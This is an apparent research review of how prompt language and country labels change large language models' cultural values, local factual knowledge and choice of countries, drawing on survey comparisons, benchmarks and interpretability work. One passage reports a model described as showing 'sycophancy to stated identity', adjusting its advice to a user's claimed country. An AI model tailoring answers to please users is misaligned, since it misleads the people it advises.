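The evidence for the country label is stronger. Jeripity Venkata reports that adding the label changed scores by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared with 0.32 to 0.75 for changing the language. A weakness is that the unlabeled English prompts were run only for the United States. The wording of those prompts doesn't depend on the user's country, but the judges' instructions always named it, even when the prompt didn't. The judges therefore scored the baseline as advice to an American and everything else as advice to somebody from another country.

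The study treats English as Nigeria's native language, so the unlabeled Nigerian prompts were identical to the American ones. The advice scored 4.17 when the judges thought it was for a Nigerian and 4.23 when they thought it was for an American, so which country the judges had in mind made little difference, at least here. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the prompts lowered the score from 4.17 to 3.78, with the language and the judges' instructions unchanged. This is the study's cleanest test of the label, but it covers only one country and doesn't measure the effect of language, because all the Nigerian prompts were in English.

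The study's main claim is much less secure. It says the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, according to the World Values Survey. This depends on matching each dilemma with a relevant survey question, and most of the matches seem to be wrong. The study measures attitudes to authority with question 71, which the survey's data catalog lists as confidence in the government (World Values Survey, 2024). It measures attitudes to gender roles with question 75, which is listed as confidence in universities (World Values Survey, 2023). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) also classes the study's "divorce" question as one about traditional authority and its "obedience" question as one about gender equality. Only two of the ten dilemmas, both matched with the importance of religion, avoid the problem.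 The comparisons between prompts don't use the survey, so these errors don't affect them.

### Whether the answers match the named country

A model's advice can change without getting closer to what people in a country think. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) tested this by putting 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages. The models were available in 2024 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Each language was paired with one country, such as Hindi with India and Arabic with Egypt, and native speakers corrected the translations. Some prompts asked the model to answer as a human, and others as a person of a particular nationality.

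For each question, they correlated the model's answers with people's answers across the 11 countries. An English prompt that names no country gives every country the same answer, so it has no correlation to report. The preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), gives these averages for the other three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Hofstede's six dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
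| Local language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The model's answers best matched those of people in a country when the prompt was in English and named the country. Naming the country in a local-language prompt made the match worse. This is surprising because the local-language questions from the World Values Survey followed the official translations that people in those countries had answered.

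One likely reason is that changing the language adds differences that have nothing to do with the population. The models' answers varied about as much between languages as between named countries, but the variation between languages bore little relation to how people differ. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), however, reports that language can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. The two findings are compatible because the correlations for language alone are above zero, though much lower than those for naming the country.

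A model's answers can shift in the right direction and still not resemble those of people in the country. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also correlated the models' answers with each country's answers across all the World Values Survey questions in their analysis. When they told the models in English to answer as an Indian person, the answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' and 0.67 with Germans'. When the prompt was in Hindi and also named India, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.61. Combining Hindi with the country's name matched Indians' answers better than using either alone, but the match was still poor. The models' answers, including those of the Chinese models, generally stayed closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan.

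Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar pattern with two countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They gave Hofstede's survey to four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The prompts were in English or Chinese and named the United States, China or neither. The table gives the average distance between the models' scores and a country's on each of Hofstede's six dimensions, calculated from the study's totals. The scales run from roughly 0 to 100, and a smaller distance means a closer match.

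| Prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 18 | 37 |
| Chinese, no country named | 24 | 32 |
| English, that country named | 19 | 26 |
| Chinese, that country named | 24 | 29 |

The study reports that cultural prompts reduced the total distance by 18.7% in English and 4.9% in Chinese. In English, the distance to China fell by 29.8%, while the distance to the United States, which the models already resembled, rose by 4.2%. The English reduction therefore came from naming China, and it doesn't show that cultural prompts help in general. GPT-4.1 came closest to China when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country, while both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under every prompt.

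*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, December 2025) used only English prompts but tested eight models and six countries. With no country named, five of the models were closest to the United States. Naming each country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. For DeepSeek V3.1, it fell from 1,037 to 792, a drop of 24% (the study reports 31%, apparently because it divided by the smaller number). For the eighth model, Llama 3.1 405B, it rose by 27%.

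Naming France increased the models' total distance from France by 13.6%, and all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. Luther and Brown think this is because American culture dominates how the models represent the West. In the study by Tao and colleagues, naming Finland similarly moved GPT-4o's answers away from Finland's.

The distances in both studies should be treated with some caution because Hofstede's formulas include constants that researchers set themselves, and a different choice can change which country a model seems closest to. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoided comparing absolute scores for this reason. DeepSeek-V3, prompted in English with no country named, had a total distance from the United States of 68.5 in one of Luther and Brown's studies and 97.1 in the other. The direction of a large change, such as the improvement for China, is more reliable than the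 distance.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Countries are well known to differ on religion and sexual morality, and models may do better on these topics than on ordinary manners. In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues published a study of manners in which the main prompts were in English and named the society. In the human data, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario, such as arguing at a party, combines one of 15 behaviors with one of 10 situations. Four models estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society.

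| Model | Compression ratio | Correlation across societies | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The compression ratios mean that the models understated the differences between societies by more than half, and the low correlations mean that they were often wrong about which societies were more permissive. Noise in the survey and in the models' answers explains only a little of the low correlations, since correcting for noise raises them only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

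The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. This doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's low correlation with the survey ratings. When the researchers asked GPT-5 how university students would answer, its correlation with the students' ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

Within a single society, the models' estimates of how acceptable people find each scenario correlated with the survey at between 0.83 and 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. Their ratings were also more spread out across scenarios than people's, so the compression isn't due to a general tendency to rate near the middle of the scale. The study can't show whether the models have little information about how societies differ or the prompts fail to elicit it.

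The results varied a lot by behavior. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In all four models, the correlation was higher for behaviors that respondents were more likely to call vulgar. This may be because people write more about cultural differences in kissing than in where it's polite to read a newspaper, but 15 behaviors are too few to be sure.

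Eriksson and colleagues tested the effect of language by repeating 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's survey. They kept the society's name in the prompt. The correlation rose by 0.04 for Claude and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other three models. The mean error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. The compression ratio improved more, and for Claude it doubled from 0.41 to 0.82.

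Larger differences between societies may not be accurate. Suppose a model gives higher ratings in Turkish than in German, whichever society the question is about. Asking about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German would then make Turks look more permissive than Germans, whether or not they are. The researchers checked for this by asking about each of four societies (Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey) in English and in all four societies' languages.

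GPT-5.4's compression ratio was 0.36 in English and 0.75 when the prompts about each society were in that society's own language. When the prompts about all four societies shared one language, the ratio averaged 0.36 again, so the whole increase came from using a different language for each society. To test whether prompts in, say, Turkish brought out real knowledge about Turkey, the researchers measured how much of the surveyed differences each model recovered, on a scale where 1 means all of them. In English, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.48. Using each society's own language changed these scores by between −0.07 and 0.16, and none of the changes was larger than its standard error. With only four societies, the test could easily miss a modest improvement, but it gives no good reason to think that the extra differences were accurate.

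Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a simpler comparison, because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Even when the prompt named the country, none of the four models recovered the surveyed differences between the two in either language. On the same scale, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic.

The researchers also asked about the scenarios without naming any society. In three of the four models, the resulting ratings were closest to those the same model had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to the ones it had given for Australia, with the United States second. The models default to their own picture of America, but that picture is inaccurate, and their ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had told the survey. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close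 their survey ratings were to the models' ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

In this study, local-language prompts slightly improved the correlations when the society was also named, but lowered them in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study. The models here are newer, and they predicted how other people would answer instead of answering as them. Either difference could matter, and the wording of the label alone makes a considerable difference.

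### Three ways to name a country

In a July 2026 study, Wedgwood and colleagues compared three labels that name a country. One gives information about the user ("I am from Jordan"), one asks the model to play a role ("Answer as if you are from Jordan"), and one asks for a prediction ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"). They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 countries. They measured how much each prompt reduced the distance between the model's answers and the country's, compared with asking the plain question in English. The table shows this reduction. The original distance was between 0.31 and 0.37, and negative numbers mean that the answers moved further away.

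| Model | Language only | "I am from ..." | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made the match slightly worse in three of the four models, even though it changed many answers. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three labels worked about equally well. Even the best results reduced the original distance by only about a fifth. Gemini's figure leaves out about a fifth of the questions, mostly because the model refused to answer them.

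The labels were in the language of each country's survey, so the study isn't fully crossed. It can't show whether asking about Jordan in English would have worked better than asking in Arabic, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's results would suggest.

"I am from Jordan" may have had a small effect because it isn't a request for the model to change anything. Somebody who mentions their country and then asks whether God is important might want the model's own answer. A low score for prediction means the model guessed wrong, but a low score for this label isn't clearly a failure.

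The improvements were largest for countries whose values differ greatly from those of English-speaking countries, including Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. They were concentrated in questions about religion. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict the high level of trust in China. The models seem to capture the best-known contrasts between countries roughly, but not much detail beyond that.

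### When naming the country is worth it

The case for cultural prompting is mostly practical. A company with customers in Egypt can add a sentence naming the country to the model's instructions without retraining anything. The sentence can be in English even if customers write in Arabic, though the studies here didn't test that combination. The results for France and Finland are a reason to check the prompt's effect against local survey data first. A prompt that asks for a prediction also seems safer than one that asks the model to act as an Egyptian.

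Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can produce stereotypes. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade, my answer is". The researchers noticed these stereotypes while processing the answers and didn't count them, so we don't know how common they are. Stereotypes can also be harder to spot. A model that answers every question about Jordan with the most religious option will match the survey better than one that gives American answers, but it will misrepresent Jordanians who disagree.

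Even an accurate national average is a poor guide to one person. Naming the country is most useful when the question is about other people, such as how a host in Cairo will react to a late guest, and less useful when the user is deciding how to live. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to give up her career may mention Nigeria to explain the pressure from her family. If the model infers that she shares her family's view, naming the country has made its advice worse.

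Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's reliance on the country label as "sycophancy to stated identity", where sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear. That is a little harsh, because a user's country is often relevant and the model has no better source for it than the user. But the model can't check the claim, and the label doesn't show how long the user has lived there or whether they belong to a minority. It can also be ambiguous, since an Indian student in Berlin could truthfully name either India or Germany.

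The more common problem is that users don't mention a country at all, so the language of the prompt may be the only clue. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found that models often give English-centered answers even when writing in another language, but can give more local ones when the prompt supplies the cultural context. They call this difference in performance the "explicit-implicit localization gap". Jeripity Venkata's averages suggest that models do use the prompt's language as a clue, and that it has about half the effect of a label. But a model that treats every Arabic speaker as Egyptian will be wrong about most of them. When the answer depends on the country, it would be better for the model to ask which country the user means.

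## How prompt language affects cultural facts and the countries a model writes about

A prompt's language can change the content of an answer as well as the values in it. If a user asks what people eat at weddings in a particular country, the language may affect whether the model gets the facts right. It may also affect which country the model describes when the user doesn't name one.

### Everyday facts in two languages

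In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested models on 500 questions about everyday life in each of 16 countries and regions. Each question named the place, so its language gave no extra clue about which place the user meant. Usually five people from the place supplied the accepted answers, and a model's reply counted as correct if it contained any of those answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models from 2023 and 2024.

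| Questions about | GPT-4, local language | GPT-4, English | Claude 3 Opus, local language | Claude 3 Opus, English | Qwen1.5-72B, local language | Qwen1.5-72B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 80.95 | 69.68 | 78.95 | 64.42 | 60.53 | 56.53 |
| Spain | 79.00 | 67.91 | 78.78 | 61.30 | 70.04 | 63.33 |
| Indonesia | 77.50 | 70.00 | 78.02 | 62.81 | 65.31 | 63.54 |
| Mexico | 77.45 | 63.15 | 75.57 | 58.35 | 70.15 | 61.48 |
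| China | 77.32 | 70.89 | 76.90 | 66.98 | 78.27 | 66.88 |
| Greece | 70.43 | 68.70 | 69.24 | 61.09 | 32.93 | 61.96 |
| Azerbaijan | 62.05 | 64.61 | 69.62 | 60.66 | 36.89 | 59.06 |

GPT-4 scored 14 points higher on the questions about Mexico in Spanish than in English. One likely reason is that people mostly write about everyday life in Mexico in Spanish, and the model recalls those facts more easily in that language. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring. The annotators answered in their own language and then translated their answers into English. For the holiday when families reunite in China, one of the two most common answers became "spring festival". If a model replied "Lunar New Year", the scoring program would reject this correct answer unless the list of accepted answers included it.

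Qwen1.5-72B shows the opposite problem. It got 62% of the Greek questions right in English but only 33% in Greek, so it had learned many of the facts but its Greek was too weak to use them. Myung and colleagues conclude that models generally do better in the local language when it has plenty of training text, and in English when it has little. Claude 3 Opus is an exception, scoring 9 points higher in Azerbaijani than in English. The result depends on how well the particular model handles the language, and the amount of text available is only a rough guide to that.

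A prompt in the local language can indicate the country and help the model recall local facts, but both benefits can disappear if the model is weak in that language. BLEnD's questions already name the country, so the local language can only help with recall. It helped GPT-4 slightly in Greek but not in Azerbaijani. For a model that is weak in Greek, such as Qwen1.5, an English question that names Greece is the better choice.

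The language of a prompt can also mislead a model. When asked in Korean, GPT-4 scored 81% on questions about South Korea and 49% on questions about North Korea. Many of its wrong answers about North Korea described life in the South, and about 18% of the wrong answers that people reviewed used words found only in South Korean speech. The answer key for North Korea is also weaker, because three of its five annotators had spent less than half their lives there.

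### Local facts in newer models

For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local sources. These questions are much harder than BLEnD's. One Malay question asks how many times the Murut Kolor people strike a gong at the end of a man's funeral, and how many times for a woman's. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model answered correctly and the percentage it answered correctly of those it tried to answer. The table shows four of the 21 models.

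| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Doubao 2.0 Pro H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.9 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 56.8 | 44.5 | 11.3 | 55.7 |
| French | 79.7 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 48.0 |
| Indonesian | 62.9 | 45.4 | 61.3 | 42.6 |
| Korean | 73.9 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 34.0 |
| Japanese | 52.8 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Thai | 71.0 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 30.9 |
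| Russian | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| Spanish | 68.2 | 54.8 | 61.6 | 52.1 |
| Malay | 70.4 | 51.8 | 39.1 | 33.4 |

Each language has its own questions, so a lower score in Japanese than in French doesn't mean that a model knows less about Japan than about France. The Japanese questions include more difficult history, while the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, beat GPT-5.5 by 11 points in Chinese but trailed it by 28 in Korean. Differences in difficulty can't explain that reversal. Chen and colleagues attribute such patterns to training data, which is plausible. They also gave the 84 French questions to two small models of the same size. The one trained mainly for French answered 11 correctly (13.10%) and a general multilingual model answered 3 (3.57%), a difference of only eight questions.

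Claude Opus 4.7's score of 11.3 in Chinese probably understates its knowledge of China. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9, and declining to answer lowers the score. Across all languages, Opus 4.7 declined 39% of the time and gave fewer wrong answers than any other model. A user may prefer no answer to a confident mistake. In a separate test, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

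Gemini's lead also needs some caution, mainly because of how the questions were selected. The developers tried each question on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and reviewed those that the models usually got right. They then replaced some of these or made them harder, and newer models from the same companies would probably have answered the original versions correctly too. They did not screen the questions with Gemini in this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers, but this seems to have mattered little, because its judgments matched people's in 98% of a sample of 600, and the rate was also 98% for its own answers. The answer key has at least one mistake, giving 1916 as the year Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal, which happened in 1815.

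Chen and colleagues also tested whether translating the questions into English helped. The score rose from 21.1 to 25.5, although they had found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. This is the reverse of GPT-4's result in Spanish. But even the higher score is below the overall score of any of the 21 models in the main test, so the comparison probably used either harder questions or a weak model, which has more to gain from switching to English.

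### Which country a model picks

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, studied which countries models write about when a question doesn't name one. They wrote 1,320 such questions with the help of GPT-5.1, on subjects from family values to rivers, and translated them into 24 languages. A typical prompt asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to choose the place and answer briefly. Another model then identified the countries in each answer.

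The eight models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, usually chose a country where the prompt's language is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, to 78% for GPT-4o mini. It also varied by language, as the table shows for all eight models combined. The percentages for Japan and the United States are calculated from the study's counts.

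| Prompt language | Country where the language is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27% | 19% |
| Russian | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| Chinese | 48% | 20% | 14% |
| Korean | 59% | 10% | 12% |
| Spanish | 66% | 8% | 6% |
| Arabic | 69% | 5% | 4% |
| Swahili | 78% | 2% | 4% |
| Assamese | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

When prompted in English, the models chose Japan more often than the United States, and nearly as often as all the countries where English is official combined. Excluding countries where the prompt's language is official, Japan received about 13,300 mentions across the 24 languages, the United States 9,500 and India 3,900. The "all" in the study's title is an exaggeration, since five models chose Japan more often than the United States, two chose the United States more often, and Gemini tied. Japan was ahead in 12 of the 23 languages other than Japanese. It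 was also less prominent on politics and history, and the United States led on geography and economics.

The prompts in this study explicitly asked models to choose a place. Without that instruction, a model might give a general answer or ask which country the user meant. People might also choose somewhere with well-known traditions, but the study has no human answers for comparison. The preference for Japan is compatible with the earlier finding that models' ratings of manners mostly look American when no society is named, because a model can pick Japan as an interesting example and still judge behavior by its idea of American norms.

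A model that chooses the local country may also know little about it. Models tended to choose the local country more often, and to write about a narrower range of countries, in languages with less text on the web. In Amharic, 77% of the answers were about Ethiopia, but GPT-4 answered only 26% of BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia correctly in that language. The two studies used different models, but recognizing that a prompt in Amharic probably comes from Ethiopia is easier than knowing how Ethiopians live.

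The program that identified countries was 98% accurate on 264 answers that the researchers checked by hand. The answers were all in English, Spanish, Catalan or Basque, so its accuracy in Amharic or Assamese is unknown.

### When the preference appears in training

To find out where the concentration comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developers release versions from several stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, and further training produces the final model. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned each country, calculated from the study's counts and excluding answers with no usable location. All the prompts were in English.

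| Model | Country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 5% | 32% | 37% |
| OLMo 3 7B | United States | 26% | 17% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 5% | 12% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 8% | 49% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 5% | 28% | 17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 19% | 30% | 29% |

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, and later training reversed it only partly or not at all. The researchers also calculated normalized entropy, which is 1 when mentions are spread evenly across countries and 0 when they all go to one. It fell during fine-tuning in every OLMo model, for example from 0.84 to 0.63 in OLMo 2 7B.

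Fernandez de Landa and colleagues say that fine-tuning increases the focus on both Japan and the United States, but the evidence is stronger for Japan. In OLMo 3 7B, the American share fell by half between the base and final models. The researchers made the same comparison for eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight, but mentions of the United States fell in four, including all three Qwen models.

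Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a prompt with sample questions and answers. OLMo 3's base model still produced no usable location for 608 of the 1,320 questions. The difference in prompts doesn't seem to explain the result, because three final OLMo models still favored Japan and the United States when given the base models' prompt. The experiment shows where in training the change occurs, but not why. The researchers didn't check whether the example conversations used in training mention Japan unusually often. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so others could check.

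### Local names and local knowledge

A story in French looks more French if it mentions croissants, but a model needs very little knowledge of France to mention them. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a text's apparent culture comes from clues like this. They analyzed 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese from 12 models. Some were short sentence completions, and the rest were stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations.

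A language model picked out cultural markers in the stories and reports, including foods, festivals, places and people's names. It then rated from 1 to 7 how relevant each marker was to the cultural context associated with each of the three languages. For each text, the researchers calculated:

advantage = average relevance to the text's own context − average relevance to the other two

The advantage appeared in both kinds of text in all three languages, ranging from 2.4 points for English stories to 4.8 for French news. On its own, this might suggest that the models adapt well to each language's culture.

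Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the language each marker came from. They gave it the original marker, an English translation, and the translation with any names replaced by the same placeholder. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Version of the marker | Accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% | 0.99 |
| Translated into English | 72.1% | 0.58 |
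| Translated, with names hidden | 55.8% | 0.34 |

The first figure means little, because a classifier can tell Chinese characters from French words without any cultural knowledge. For example, one marker from a Chinese text was 哈佛大学, which no longer obviously comes from a Chinese text once it is translated as "Harvard University".

Hiding the names is a less clear-cut test, because a name like "Beijing" is an easy clue for the classifier but also part of the story's content. The fall in accuracy from 72% to 56% shows how much the classifier relied on names, though some of what it lost may have been genuine local detail. Accuracy stayed above chance, so the remaining foods, customs and objects did differ between languages, but this doesn't show that the models described them correctly.

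Only 6.6% of the stories and news reports contained a marker that the system kept. The prompts were about jobs and didn't ask for local detail, which may explain the low figure. The system may also have missed some markers, and the researchers didn't measure how often that happened. They translated the markers one at a time, so the test can't detect differences in plot or in how characters treat each other. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translates whole answers so that a judging model can score the same answer in more than one language.

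An invented example shows why even a convincing local detail isn't enough. Suppose a user asks for a description of a typical breakfast but doesn't name a country. In English, the model describes eggs, bacon, toast and coffee. In Spanish, it describes chilaquiles (fried tortilla pieces in salsa), beans and *café de olla*. Mexico is a realistic choice, since about 27% of answers to Spanish prompts in the Japan study mentioned it. If we translate the answer and remove the names of the dishes, the tortillas, salsa and coffee with cinnamon remain, so its Mexican content doesn't depend on Spanish words.

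The answer could still be bad. It wouldn't help a user in Madrid who wanted to know what people eat there, and even for Mexico it might describe a leisurely weekend breakfast rather than what most people eat before work. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in BLEnD, where it often answered food questions about West Java with *seblak*, one of the region's best-known dishes, regardless of the question. Reviewers judged 48% of a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypical.

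A follow-up message would better test whether the model understands the culture. Suppose the user adds, in Spanish, that her devout Catholic mother-in-law is coming for breakfast on a Friday in Lent. A model that understood the situation would leave out meat without being told, while one that had only learned to associate Spanish with chilaquiles might suggest adding chorizo.

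## Why language and culture come apart inside a model, and attempts to fix it

When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and GPT-4o answered green when the question mentioned Japan. The model had learned the fact but didn't use it when the language of the question was the only clue to the country. In other cases a model may never have learned the fact, and a fix for one problem may not help with the other.

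### The text a model learns from

The simplest explanation is that models are trained on far more English than any other language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA-2's training text was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Even that small Chinese share came to 2.6 billion tokens.

Too little text certainly hurts a model's command of a language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages and studied why they did worse outside English. One reason was that the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model to process, broke Arabic words into small fragments, even though the researchers had built it from equal amounts of text in all five languages. The models' first few layers then had to reassemble the words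 before later layers could work with their meaning. This helps explain weak Arabic, but not why a model with good Japanese associates pumpkins with the colour orange.

Another possible cause is who wrote the training text. Much of the text about a smaller culture may be in English and by outsiders, who tend to write about what strikes a visitor. Residents rarely write down what everyone there already knows. This could explain why Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described windmills and tulip fields. But Dutch tourist boards also write about windmills, so the description may not come from outsiders' writing, and nobody seems to have tested this cause separately. An experimenter could train two small models on equal amounts of English text about one country, using text by outsiders for one model and translations of residents' writing for the other.

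### What later training adds

After fine-tuning a model on example conversations, developers usually add preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to produce whichever of two answers a rater preferred. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after these stages, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. This training moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, with no similar shift relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia. Because the measure is relative, a model could also have moved closer to Jordanian opinion, but by less.

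Researchers found a similar pattern in English dialects. The models read conversations from a word-guessing game and had to work out the secret word. Their accuracy differed by about one percentage point between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers before the later training, and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards. Fine-tuning one version of Mistral 7B raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers.

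For three of the four chat models, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than directly from raters in a few countries. GPT-4 may have passed on the tastes of the people who rated its own answers, though that can't be determined from the study. Bias in a reward model, which scores answers during training, also doesn't always carry over to the chat model. The reward model for Starling, one of the four, rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but Starling itself didn't seem to pick up this bias.

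The example conversations may matter more than the ratings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions about contested topics at many points during training. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15 instead. This fits the OLMo results, in which the focus on Japan appeared during fine-tuning.

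Preference optimization on a standard dataset usually changed the models' positions much less, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to raters comparing answers that express similar values, because choosing between such answers teaches the model little about values. When they built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, preference optimization could change a model's positions.

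In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests, and gave the same requests to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely within every country on both dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the map's secular, self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of people's preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

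When a model wrote four answers to the same request, as it might for a rater, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. A Brazilian rater who prefers a religious answer may therefore have none to choose from. Recruiting raters in more countries will achieve little unless developers also give them more varied answers to compare.

### Reading a model's intermediate layers

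None of this explains how training in one language affects answers in another. To study that, researchers look at what happens inside an open model between the question and the answer.

A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with an entry for every token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens performs this final step early:

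probabilities after layer j = softmax(U · hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the vector after layer j, U is the table of vocabulary entries, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaMA-2. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word *fleur*. The correct continuation was 花, "flower". They used Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, so they could read both probabilities directly. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the translation tasks went through three phases:

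- In layers 1–40, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability.
- In layers 41–70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one.
- In layers 71–80, the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that are closer to English words than to Chinese ones, since the training text was mostly English. On this view, "flower" is just the nearest label for the concept. Many people would say that the model thinks in English and translates at the end. Wendler and colleagues are more cautious because most of the content of the middle vectors lies in directions that have little effect on the next token, so the logit lens can't detect it.

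Later work has weakened even the claim about English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same vectors in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens showed the most English. The language of the task was more prominent with a "tuned lens", which first learns a correction for each layer, and with a third method, which ignores words and compares each vector with the typical vectors of each language.

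None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final state, so it could hide an intermediate step in English, and the third method may mostly detect the language of the prompt. But the logit lens itself showed English to be less prominent in Aya-23 and Apertus, which have stronger multilingual abilities than LLaMA-2.

Harrasse and colleagues asked instead whether the same parts of a model respond to the same meaning in different languages. They trained a second network to break each layer's activity into features, patterns that become active for particular kinds of text. For each feature, they calculated the share of its activity in each language, p, and combined the shares into a multilingual score:

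H = −Σ p log p

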